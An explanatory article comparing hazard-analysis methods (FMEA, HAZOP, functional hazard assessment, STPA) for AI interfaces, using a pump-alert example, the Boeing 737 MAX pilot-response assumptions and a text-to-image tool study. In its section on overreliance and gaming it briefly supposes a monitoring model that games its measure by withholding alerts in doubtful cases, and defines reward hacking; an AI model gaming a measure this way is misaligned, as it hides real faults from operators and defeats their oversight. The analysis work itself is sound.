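# Human-factors hazard analysis for AI system interfaces

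## Hazard analysis and the three interface problems

Hazard analysis is the practice of working out, before a system goes into use, how it could cause harm. It belongs to safety engineering, which took shape around the Second World War. According to Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, military operators recognised then that many accidents came from avoidable flaws in technology and human factors. Aviation, the chemical industry and medical-device makers have since developed their own methods. Human-factors hazard analysis is the part of this work that examines what an operator sees, believes and does, and how the equipment shapes it.

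A loss is an outcome that stakeholders want to avoid, such as an injury, a wrong decision or reduced autonomy. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss under unfavourable conditions. Leveson and Thomas (2018), who wrote a handbook on one of the newer methods, illustrate the difference with a nuclear plant. A release of radioactive material is a hazard, but whether anyone dies also depends on the wind and the distance to the nearest city, which the plant's engineers may be unable to control. The handbook counts any outcome that a stakeholder finds unacceptable as a loss, including lost customer satisfaction, so an analyst can list a user's loss of autonomy. However, the analysis covers that loss only if someone lists it, and the older methods were developed around crashes, leaks and breakdowns.

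An AI interface is where a person encounters the output of an AI system, such as an alert on a monitor, a suggested diagnosis, a chat window or a button that approves an action. Overreliance, gaming and loss of user agency can all arise at these interfaces even when the software works as its designers intended. This makes them hard to analyze with any method that starts with a search for a malfunction.

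### Four methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes through a system piece by piece. The team lists the functions of a component, or the steps of a process, and writes down how each could go wrong. These are the failure modes. For every failure mode the team records the effect and scores its severity (S), then the cause and how likely it is to occur (O), then the existing controls and how hard the failure would be to detect (D). Each score runs from 1 to 10, and their product is the risk priority number:

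RPN = S × O × D

The team then recommends actions, starting with the failure modes that have the highest RPNs. *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* (Wheeler, 2011) gives the usual scale, on which a detection score of 10 means that the failure is impossible to detect in advance. Rismani and colleagues describe the scale the other way round, with 10 for the most likely detection, but that would rank an obvious failure above a hidden one. Some teams also set a cut-off. *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, an FMEA of a radiotherapy technique, selected failure modes with an RPN of 100 or more for further evaluation.

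Multiplying the scores has a known weakness. They are ranks, so an 8 is worse than a 4, but nobody has shown it to be twice as bad, and the product of ranks has no clear meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) gives the example of two failures that both score 192, one with severity 3 and occurrence 8, the other with severity 8 and occurrence 3 (detection is 8 in both). A frequent nuisance therefore gets the same priority as a rare serious injury. Detection seems to be the hardest score to settle. *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA* reports that when specialists from several institutions scored failures in radiotherapy, they reached consensus more easily on severity and occurrence than on detection.

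This matters for interfaces because a person often has to detect the failure. In an example from Quality America's *Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis*, someone mistypes a product ID and the firm is about to ship the wrong product. An accounting clerk compares the purchase order with the order form while preparing the invoice, and the failure gets a detection score of 4 because of this check. The score therefore depends on the clerk continuing to compare the two documents carefully.

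A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) looks for ways a system could depart from its intended behaviour. The method originated in the process industries in the 1970s. The team divides the system into elements, or nodes, identifies the parameters that matter at each one, and combines every parameter with a set of guide words. For example, "more" applied to temperature means the temperature is too high, and "reverse" applied to flow means product flows backwards. The standard list, reproduced in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (Guiochet, 2016), also includes "no", "less", "as well as" (the intention plus something extra), "part of" (only some of the intention), "other than" (something quite different) and words for timing and order. The team then looks for the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation.

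The guide words are meant to prompt ideas, and the results depend a good deal on who takes part and which parameters they choose. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Guiochet applied an adapted HAZOP to a robotic walker that helps patients stand up. Standing up alone had nine conditions, which combined with six guide words to give 54 possible deviations. One deviation applies "no" to the condition that the robot is in front of the patient. In that case, the patient tries to stand while the robot is out of position, and may fall.

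Aviation engineers use functional hazard assessment (FHA) to decide how much a failure would matter. (Leveson and Thomas use the same initials for fault hazard analysis, a different technique.) Vilaginés (2023), in *What is Functional Hazard Assessment and How to Perform it?*, describes a top-down, qualitative examination of functions, which engineers usually conduct for both the whole aircraft and its systems. For example, the function of slowing the aircraft on the ground might be lost, work only partly, or come on during takeoff. Engineers call these failure conditions and give each one a severity class. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, lists five classes in *System Design and Analysis* (2024): no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous and catastrophic. The class determines how rare the condition has to be. A catastrophic condition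 must be so improbable that nobody expects it during the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of that type.

These classes depend partly on crew workload. A minor condition may slightly increase the crew's work, while a hazardous one may increase it so much that the crew can't be relied on to perform its tasks accurately or completely. An engineer who picks a class is therefore also predicting what pilots will notice and how fast they will act. The FAA's 2024 revision puts new emphasis on documenting pilot response times, as Congress instructed after the Boeing 737 MAX accidents.

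System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is the method in Leveson and Thomas's handbook. Its four steps run from the losses down to their causes:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up.
3. Go through the control actions and find the unsafe ones.
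4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why an unsafe control action might occur, or why a safe one might have no effect.

An unsafe control action (UCA) is a control action that leads to a hazard in a particular context. The controller may fail to give it, give it when it does harm, give it too early, too late or out of order, or apply it for the wrong length of time. Each UCA entry has to include the context, because a command like automatic braking is unsafe only in certain situations, such as a normal takeoff.

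A controller, whether software or a person, acts on a model of the thing it controls. Leveson and Thomas call a person's model a mental model. They describe a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. Because of a soft touchdown and a crosswind, the switches that sense weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers would not deploy. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as they always had, and raised engine power to stop sooner. The plane accelerated instead and hit an embankment. Leveson and Thomas cite the accident as one of many that no component failure explains.

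The STPA handbook also reports that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at lower cost. These claims come from proponents of the method, and the handbook cites presentations at STPA workshops for some of the evidence. Independent researchers have since applied both FMEA and STPA to a text-to-image tool.

### One alert, analysed three ways

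Suppose a chemical plant installs a model that monitors the sound of its pumps. When the model estimates that a bearing is about to fail, an alert appears on the control-room screen, and the operator is meant to check the pump and either stop it or dismiss the alert. Twice a shift, the operator also walks round and listens to the pumps in person. A pump that keeps running with a failed bearing may leak solvent. The plant and all the scores below are invented.

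An FMEA team would list the function "warn of a failing bearing" and the failure mode "no warning". The effect is a leak, which the team rates 8 for severity. The cause is a kind of noise missing from the training data, which they rate 3 for occurrence. The control is the operator's round, during which the operator can usually hear a bad bearing, so the team rates detection 4. The RPN is 8 × 3 × 4 = 96, just under a cut-off of 100.

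After a year in which the alerts are nearly always right, the operator shortens the rounds and then drops them on busy shifts. The model and the pumps have not changed, but a fair detection score is now perhaps 9, which raises the RPN to 216. The worksheet still lists 96. FMEA allows the team to write 9 at the start, but they would have to foresee this change in the operator's habits, and no column on the worksheet prompts them to.

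A HAZOP team could treat the alert as one node and the operator's response as another:

| Guide word | Deviation of the alert | Deviation of the operator's response |
|---|---|---|
| No | No alert for a failing bearing | Operator takes no action |
| More | More alerts than one person can check | Operator stops sound pumps as well |
| Part of | Alert names the pump but gives no evidence | Operator stops the pump without checking it |
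| Other than | Alert names the wrong pump | Operator dismisses the alert to clear the screen |
| Late | Alert appears after the leak has begun | Operator acts after the leak has begun |

Two entries in the right-hand column resemble the interface problems. Stopping a pump without a check is overreliance if the alerts do not deserve that much trust, and dismissing alerts to clear the screen could be gaming. Both entries depend on how the team worded the design intention. If the intention had been "operator responds to the alert", an unchecked response would have satisfied it, and the guide word "part of" would have turned up nothing useful. The dropped rounds are missing from the table because the team made no node for them.

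In STPA, the loss is an injury from a leak, and the hazard is a pump running with a failed bearing. The operator is a controller whose control action is to stop the pump, and the alert is feedback. One unsafe control action (UCA) is that the operator does not stop the pump while its bearing is failing. The analyst then has to explain why this would happen. In one plausible loss scenario, the operator believes that no alert means the bearings are sound, because that was true for months and no display shows the faults the model missed. This suggests a design change, such as a regular report of faults that maintenance staff found and the model did not.

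The control structure may also include a manager who controls the operator by setting targets. If one target is to close every alert within five minutes, the operator can meet it by dismissing alerts unread. STPA gives the analyst a place to record both scenarios, but the analyst still has to think of them.

### People as parts

The operator's role therefore depends on the method. In an FMEA, a person is usually a cause of failure, like the typist with the product ID, or a means of detection, like the clerk. In a HAZOP, a person can be a node with deviations of its own. In a functional hazard assessment, the effect on the pilots is a measure of severity, and the pilots are also a source of corrective action. In STPA, the operator is a controller with a mental model.

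Writers often divide these methods into two kinds. A component-level method splits a system into parts, steps or functions and examines how each can fail or deviate. A system-level method examines how people, software and organisations control and inform one another, including when no part has failed. FMEA lies near one end and STPA near the other, but the distinction is a matter of degree. Guiochet aimed to include human activity as a source of hazard within HAZOP. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) makes "User" the first node in its analysis of an underwater robot and, at a lower level, considers people who mislabel training data. Functional hazard assessment starts from what the whole aircraft has to do. Even an FMEA can consist largely of human steps. For example, Shebl and colleagues examined the work of hospital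 teams that had mapped how staff prescribe, administer and monitor two antibiotics.

What the analyst must assume about a system's parts is a better guide to a method than whether its worksheet includes people. Leveson and Thomas list four conditions under which dividing a system works: the parts operate independently, they behave the same alone as they do in the whole, they are not subject to feedback loops, and an analyst can examine their interactions in pairs. A pump bearing comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but an operator who has watched the same alert for a year does not, because the response to today's alert depends on how the earlier ones turned out. Adding a row or a node for the operator does not remove that dependence.

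### Overreliance, gaming and loss of agency

Overreliance means accepting or depending on AI output more than its quality warrants. A high acceptance rate is therefore not evidence of overreliance unless someone also measures how often the output is wrong. For example, an operator who follows an alert that is right 99 times in 100 may be behaving sensibly. One source of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself.

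Gaming means satisfying a check or measure while defeating its purpose. The operator who dismisses alerts to meet the five-minute target is gaming. A system optimised on a measure can also game it. If the plant retrained its model to reduce the number of alerts that operators dismiss, the model could do so by issuing no alert in doubtful cases, some of which are real faults.

User agency is a user's capacity to form their own beliefs and values and to act on them. Its loss is harder to see at the pump, where the operator has a narrow task and someone else has set the goal. The loss matters more when people bring an AI system their own questions about work, health or relationships. Overreliance can lead to a loss of agency, but either can occur without the other. A person may rely too much on the system by trusting one wrong answer, yet still be fully in charge of their life. Someone who repeatedly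 hands over decisions to a system may lose agency even if its advice is good.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), covers some of these problems. It lists 1,725 risks from 74 documents, sorted into 24 subdomains. The subdomain "overreliance and unsafe use" is broader than the definition above because it includes emotional dependence and treating the system as a person. "Loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who delegate key decisions and systems whose decisions diminish human control. The two overlap, since the description of overreliance mentions compromised autonomy. Gaming has no subdomain of its own. Cheating by people falls under fraud and manipulation, and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training measure without doing what the designers wanted, falls under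 AI that pursues its own goals. An operator who clears the screen to meet a target does not fit well under either.

Slattery and colleagues suggest that organisations use the subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. At the chemical plant, this would at least raise the subject of overreliance, but it would not identify the rounds as the weak point. The repository does not record how likely or severe the risks are, or how they interact, and Slattery and colleagues note that existing taxonomies rarely theorise how human decisions and AI behaviour interact.

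Hazard analysis also needs to distinguish use errors from emergent user behaviour. A use error happens at a particular moment, such as when the operator reads the wrong pump number or presses "dismiss" instead of "stop". Medical-device engineers look for such errors in a use-related risk analysis, which lists the user's tasks, the possible errors in each, and the harms that could follow. Emergent user behaviour arises from repeated use, adaptation or feedback, and an analyst cannot identify it by examining any single component. The dropped rounds are an example. Skipping a round was reasonable on any given day, and a trial with new operators in their first week would not have revealed the problem.

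Leveson and Thomas describe a case at the University of Graz in which the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although they were the same production parts used in the certified aircraft. The simulator's software left out the slight downward pitch that pilots feel as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that feedback, pilots braked longer and harder than necessary, which broke the pedals. An FMEA of the pedal could have listed "pedal breaks" and recommended a stronger one. The better remedy was to change the software, but to find it, someone had to ask why pilots used the same pedals differently in the simulator.

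### Judging an analysis

Three questions are enough to judge how an analysis did in a particular case: whether it named the problem, whether it could have done so with the information available at the time, and what was missing. An analysis has named a problem when it describes the behaviour and the circumstances that produce it closely enough for a designer to act. "Human error" on a worksheet is too broad to meet this standard. The second question guards against hindsight, which makes almost any outcome look foreseeable.

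We can try these questions on a case from Shebl and colleagues. In 2009, two hospital teams each carried out an FMEA on the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The researchers compared the results with incidents that staff had reported between January 2006 and January 2009. Of 22 relevant incidents, 13 were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed even though staff reported them more often than any other failure.

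So the analyses did not name the problem of omitted doses, although the teams could have found it in the reports in the hospitals' own database or by applying the guide word "no" to the step "give the dose". The teams needed a source of information beyond their own experience, as Shebl and colleagues also recommend. Twenty-two reports are few, and staff do not report everything, so the true frequency of omitted doses remains unknown. Teams can also lack time. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* reports that during a six-month trial of FMEA in a children's hospital, staff proposed 19 topics and completed 8 assessments; in seven cases the participants had no time.

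An omitted dose is a failure of a single step, and an analyst can find it in a database of past incidents. The problem with the pump alert is harder to find, because before the plant installs the alert there are no logs of how operators treat it after a year. The analyst would have to use logs from a similar plant or run a trial long enough for habits to form.

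## Pilot response in the Boeing 737 MAX safety assessment

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed into the Java Sea shortly after takeoff from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another 737 MAX 8, operating as Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, crashed near Ejere in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. In both accidents, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down because of a false sensor reading.

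Before certification, Boeing had considered this hazard in its functional hazard assessment and chosen a severity class that depended on how pilots would respond. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, later examined that reasoning in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the previous generation of 737s. During preliminary design, Boeing found that the engines and their new housings tended to pitch the nose up when the aircraft flew at a high angle of attack, the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall. Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added MCAS to counter the tendency.

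MCAS could act only while the pilots were flying manually with the flaps fully retracted. If the angle of attack exceeded a threshold, MCAS moved the stabilizer, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It moved the stabilizer back once the angle had fallen. A high reading from either of the two angle-of-attack sensors could trigger MCAS, even if that sensor was faulty.

Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later. To stop these movements for good, pilots had to disconnect the electric trim motor with two cutout switches and then trim the aircraft by hand. These steps are part of an existing emergency procedure for a "runaway stabilizer".

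### The response Boeing assumed

Boeing classed unintended MCAS operation in the normal flight envelope as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". According to the NTSB, a "major" event has a remote probability and could reduce control capability or redundancy, or increase the crew's workload. Boeing's classification covered the case in which MCAS moved the stabilizer as far as its authority allowed.

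Boeing told the NTSB about four of the assumptions it had used:

- Pilots readily recognise an uncommanded input, and can override it by moving the controls in the normal way without a specific procedure.
- Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot acts immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
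- Trained crews follow the procedures they have memorised.

Boeing made the same assumptions about pilot response for flight controls on all its models, and these assumptions were consistent with federal rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advised engineers in its guidance to assume that pilots would act immediately to relieve control forces, and therefore to treat the duration of those forces as insignificant.

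The assumed pilot response also affected the design. Because Boeing assumed that pilots would intervene quickly, it classified the failure as major and only had to show that the systems supporting MCAS met the requirements for a major hazard. A less severe classification sets weaker requirements for preventing a failure, so safety depended more on the pilots.

Boeing checked the hazard classification with pilots in an engineering simulator. The engineers made the stabilizer move at the rate and for the duration that MCAS would produce. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier, and the pilots had indications that the nose was dropping. Boeing said it was testing the response to this movement regardless of its cause. In March 2016, Boeing decided to revise MCAS to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speeds. Pilots evaluated the hazards again in a motion simulator,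 and the classification stayed the same.

The tests did not include a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. A false high reading also activates the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the left and right instruments show different airspeeds and altitudes. The simulator pilots experienced none of these effects, and the stabilizer trim safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed omitted them too.

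### What the crews faced

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. The captain's stick shaker started during takeoff, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later for its speed. Once the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. Later, it trimmed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each input, the last few only partly.

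A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several inputs they noticed the automatic trimming, and the captain set the trim switches to cutout. When he moved them back to normal, the problem returned almost at once, so he cut out the trim again. The crew worked through three checklists and trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

On 7 November 2018, between the two accidents, the FAA issued an emergency directive describing the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructing pilots to perform the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the switches in cutout. On the Ethiopian flight four months later, the crew discussed the switches after the second MCAS input, and the flight data are consistent with their using them. But the aircraft was already out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The recorder captured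 two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact, which suggests the switches were no longer in cutout. Five seconds later, MCAS trimmed the nose down again.

This sequence makes it doubtful that a clearer instruction would have been enough. The NTSB did not draw that conclusion. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, stressed in an NTSB (2019) press release that the report addressed the assumptions and left analysis of the pilots' actions to the Indonesian and Ethiopian investigators.

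### The NTSB's finding and recommendations

The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses. The crews' responses differed across the three flights, and none matched the assumptions. The evidence is preliminary data from these flights and earlier research on how competing alerts narrow attention and delay action. It does not separate the effects of the alerts from those of training or experience, but it shows that the simulator tests left out conditions the crews faced.

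Boeing could have discovered this before the accidents. Federal rules already required the analysis to consider the warning cues a crew would receive. A 2002 study by the FAA and industry had reported that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. French investigators had found that successive failure messages hindered the crew's diagnosis on Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

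In a letter to the FAA's administrator, the NTSB (2019) recommended that the agency:

1. Require Boeing to consider all possible flight deck alerts wherever its 737 MAX assessments assumed immediate and correct pilot action, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed.
2. Require the same of manufacturers for all other transport-category aeroplanes certified in the United States.
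3. Notify foreign regulators of the second recommendation and encourage them to consider it.
4. Develop methods for validating assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures.
5. Build those methods into its regulations and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance permits.
6. Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly which failure to deal with first.
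7. Require such tools on transport-category aircraft once the standards exist.

### Changes up to 2026

Changes to the aircraft have been more visible than changes to the methods used to assess it. An independent panel reviewed the redesigned MCAS and found it safe for a return to service, according to the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). The panel also asked Boeing to give the airspeed disagreement alert a suitable priority, so that pilots under a heavy workload could tell what to do first. That request was still open when the panel reported.

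Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Once the FAA has issued certain regulations, the U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* will require manufacturers of new airliners to base their assumptions about pilot response time on test data, analysis or other technical validation. The Act also required new aircraft types to have an alerting system that helps crews prioritise their actions. In December 2022, Congress waived the deadline for this system for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and required retrofits instead, according to Air Freight News' *US FAA to review Boeing cockpit alerting system for MAX 10*.

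The FAA certified the MAX 7 in August 2026 and stated that it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on human factors, crew alerting and safety assessments (FAA, 2026). It certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (2026). AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* calls this the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 Act, although Congress had already relaxed the alerting deadline.

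The MAX 10 has an enhanced angle-of-attack system. According to Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026), it reduces the chance of erroneous air data and greatly simplifies the checklist for a sensor problem. Boeing's *Certification progress reported on 737 MAX models, 777-9* (2026) states that the system should also inhibit erroneous warnings. This is a better remedy than another instruction to pilots because it gives them fewer misleading cues to sort out. AVweb reports that newly certificated 737s must have the enhanced protections from October 2027, and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029.

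Work on the methods has been slower. In response to a committee's recommendations on human error, the FAA (2022) agreed to evaluate its existing policy and industry standards. Its 2024 guidance took a further step by emphasizing response times. In October 2024, an FAA advisory subcommittee was still urging the agency to begin research on advanced alerting systems and expected the work to take several years (FAA, 2024).

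The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), an industry body, has filled part of the gap. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, published in December 2024, which covers how to identify errors, assess their severity and validate the results. A year later, GAMA published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), a guide to choosing representative pilots, because a test pilot who knows the system may respond quite differently from an airline crew on a routine flight. The FAA has also changed its evaluations of pilot training, which must now include airline pilots, according to FLYING's *FAA Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*.

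The safety argument for the 737 MAX still relies partly on pilot response. In October 2026, the FAA reviewed a software fault that can make an automated navigation function unavailable after a missed approach, which adds to the pilots' workload. According to AVweb's *FAA Clears 737 MAX Software Issue*, the agency accepted the fault because the pilots keep full control and the indications are "clear and unambiguous". Losing a navigation aid is much less serious than a runaway stabilizer, so the judgement may well be right, but it still depends on pilots noticing the fault and coping with it.

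### The pilot as a controller

In STPA, the pilot and MCAS are both controllers of the stabilizer, and the pilot has a mental model of the aircraft. An analyst would draw both controllers, along with the trim switches, the cutout switches and everything that informs the crew about the aircraft's state.

The next step is to list unsafe control actions. The crew might not set the cutout switches while MCAS is trimming the nose down on a false reading. They might set the switches too early, before bringing the aircraft back into trim, or end the cutout too soon, by restoring electric trim while the sensor is still faulty. The recorded flights contain events that resemble all three, so the list is much easier to write now than it would have been in 2016.

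The analyst then has to explain why a reasonable crew might act in this way. Harrington (2025), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses four classes of scenario that John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook, had set out in 2024. They work as follows for the first unsafe control action, with examples constructed for the MAX:

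| Class | General form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | Feedback is correct, but the controller still acts unsafely | The crew sees the trim wheel turning but keeps using the trim switches, because they stop the movement each time |
| Two | Feedback does not adequately show the situation | The stick shaker and disagreeing airspeeds lead the crew to start a different checklist |
| Three | The controller acts safely, but the command does not get through | The crew sets the cutout switches, but a wiring fault leaves the motor connected |
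| Four | The command gets through, but the process still behaves unsafely | The motor stops, but the stabilizer stays where MCAS left it and the nose remains heavy |

Boeing's simulator tests came closest to class one, since the pilots had clear feedback about the stabilizer and few distractions. The accident crews also had to deal with class two, and the Ethiopian crew faced something like class four.

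### Extending STPA to human factors

Basic STPA relies on the analyst to think of reasons for a person's actions, but many engineers have little training in human factors, so several researchers at MIT have added guidance. The doctoral thesis *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016) divides the analysis of a controller into the availability of information, its detection, the process model, the choice of action and the execution of that action. It then considers outside influences, such as workplace design and organisational pressure. Separating availability from detection is useful for the MAX because a turning trim wheel gives a crew information they may not notice while the column is shaking.

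Montes tried the extension on a US Air Force product test. He compared the results with testers' traditional safety planning and surveyed test professionals about the method's usefulness.

Megan France's 2017 work extended STPA to model how an operator interacts with the controlled system. Harrington builds on this work and aims to also cover managers, regulators and other decision-makers above the operator. Her model of a human controller has six parts: responsibilities, a way of choosing actions, a mental model, the process that updates it, a current goal, and incoming information and instructions. The current goal replaces the "current state" of a software controller because people's responses to the same information depend on their goals.

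For each part, Harrington gives analysts sentence templates to fill in. One describes a controller who knows an action is necessary but wrongly believes that a colleague has already taken it. In a cockpit, this could prompt an analyst to ask whether each pilot might think the other had set the switches.

The thesis demonstrates the process on the US system for managing safety data from over-the-counter laboratory tests. An appendix lists the scenarios that the original study of that system found for one unsafe control action, so readers can compare them with the new ones. Both this test and Montes's concern what analysts can produce and whether practitioners find it useful. Checking whether operators later behave as the scenarios predict would require observations from service. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, supervised both theses, so an independent trial would also add evidence.

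### Would the extensions have exposed the assumption?

Boeing openly stated its assumption about pilot response, and federal guidance endorsed it. Pilots tested a version of it in a simulator, but the assessment did not test it under the conditions that a real sensor failure would create. A better method therefore had to connect the pilots' task with the other effects of the same fault, rather than only note that pilots might respond late.

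STPA has an advantage here. An analyst who draws all the feedback that reaches the crew will put the stick shaker, the airspeed displays and the trim wheel on one diagram. The analyst then uses the class two template to look for ways this feedback might fail to show what is happening. This leads fairly directly to a simulator trial with a faulty sensor, which Boeing did not run.

But the diagram has to extend beyond the trim system. Harrington says that choosing what to include is critical, and accepts that no control structure is complete. If the team had drawn only the stabilizer, MCAS and the pilots, it could have missed the same alerts. A component-level method could also have found them. An FMEA of the angle-of-attack sensor, carried through to the flight deck, would list the stick shaker, the disagreement alerts and the MCAS input as effects of a single failure. It would have been less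 help in predicting how a pilot would interpret them together, because an FMEA worksheet has no place for that analysis.

Even a complete diagram does not show how the pilot will respond. The templates would have allowed the team to write the class two scenario and then dismiss it because trained crews recognise a runaway stabilizer. The assumption would have moved from the severity class to the mental model box, and the design would have stayed the same. The extensions would probably have made the assumption harder to overlook and easier to test, but someone would still have had to run the test and accept an unwelcome result.

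Harrington also argues that the MAX's safety analysis included little about the managers who chose to correct a design flaw with automation. Extending the control structure upwards shows another weakness in the process. Boeing took its assumption about pilots from FAA guidance and used it in an assessment that the FAA then approved, all without input from airline crews. The committee whose recommendations the FAA answered in 2022 proposed giving operators the assumptions behind safety assessments and using their feedback to validate those assumptions. This feedback could reveal a wrong assumption during minor incidents, provided that airlines report them and the manufacturer revises the assessment.

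### What carries over to AI interfaces

MCAS was conventional automation. Engineers specified when it would act, and it did not learn from data or generate advice. The pilots were struggling against the system, not deferring to it, so the accidents did not involve overreliance, gaming or loss of user agency and provide no evidence about whether hazard analysis can identify those problems.

The 737 MAX case is relevant to AI interfaces that rely on human response as a safety control. A designer who rates an AI error as less serious because a user will catch it, for example by checking the AI's answer, is making an assumption like Boeing's about pilots. The designer needs to test that assumption with representative users under the conditions in which the error would occur. Responses also vary, as they did between the two Lion Air crews that faced the same fault, so a single successful trial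 is weak evidence of how often the safeguard will work.

The finding on multiple alerts applies less well to AI interfaces. It holds in a control room or hospital ward where an AI alert competes with others, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with no alarm, and the user may have no reason to suspect it. Pilots also train for emergencies and follow written procedures, whereas most chatbot users have no such training or procedures.

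Another difference is that the MAX crews had minutes to understand an unfamiliar failure, while reliance on an AI system can grow over months in which nothing seems to go wrong. One of Harrington's templates describes this process. A controller responsible for verifying an input rarely encounters an error and skips the verification to save time. This template might well have led the chemical plant team to consider the operator who stops listening to the pumps. The team would still have needed to find out how soon the operator stops making rounds and how many faults the model misses after that.

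## FMEA and STPA applied to a text-to-image tool

A text-to-image model generates pictures from a written description, or prompt. Artists adopted these models early, and some soon worried about how they would affect artistic work. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) applied FMEA and STPA to one such tool. They used both methods unaltered to find out whether techniques developed for aircraft and factories could also uncover social and ethical risks.

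An image tool is a better test of the three interface problems than MCAS. The pilots tried to counteract the software, whereas an artist can accept what the tool offers, look for ways around its filters, or gradually let it do more of the creative work.

### Design of the study

Engineers usually carry out FMEA and STPA on systems they know well, but Rismani and colleagues had to gather that knowledge first. They held three 90-minute workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, who described how they worked with text-to-image models and discussed possible harms. They also read published material and held hour-long interviews with eight people who had developed or evaluated such models.

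They then chose three scopes:

- **Data processing:** how a company filters a large collection of images and captions to make a training set.
- **Integration:** how the model works alongside one filter that checks prompts and another that checks finished images.
- **Use:** how a filmmaker uses the finished tool to prepare a storyboard for a client.

The first author carried out one FMEA and one STPA for each scope, and three co-authors commented on drafts. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours.

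| Scope | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Data processing | 22 | 22 |
| Integration | 14 | 16 |
| Use | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

Rismani and colleagues present these lists as illustrations and call several of them non-exhaustive. The counts therefore depend on when the analyst stopped adding items as well as on what each method can reveal.

### Filters, teams and late requirements

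The FMEA raised the possibility that a data-processing filter for removing non-English text would also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. New words often come from marginalised groups, so the tool could fail to interpret prompts from artists in those groups. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier public discussion of this failure. They judged that 12 of the 22 failure modes in the data-processing stage had clear social or ethical implications, and that the other ten concerned image quality and the match between text and image.

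STPA revealed the same problem with new words and also led the analyst to examine how teams work together. In one unsafe control action, the team responsible for ethical requirements tells the product team what to filter, but too late for the product team to build the filters. In the integration stage, the analyst noticed that the product team tunes the model without seeing the results from the image filter, which a different team designs. The product team could keep adjusting the model without learning what kinds of unsafe image it produces.

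Both findings are precise enough for a manager to act on, by setting an earlier deadline or sharing the filter's results. Both problems can occur even when all the software works correctly. An FMEA of the filtering steps would probably have missed them because a handover between teams is not a filtering step, although an FMEA of the company's development process might have included it.

The FMEA scores are less convincing. Of the three failure modes printed for the sensitive-data filter, catching only some of the sensitive data received the highest risk priority number, 315. Not filtering the training set at all received only 80 (severity 10, occurrence 4, detection 2), while removing harmless data as well received 112 (severity 8, occurrence 7, detection 2). A company that followed this ranking would therefore deal with an overly strict filter before unfiltered data. The score of 80 assumes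 that the model's developers check, before training, that someone has filtered the data. If they came to take the filtering for granted, the detection score would be wrong for the same reason as in the pump example.

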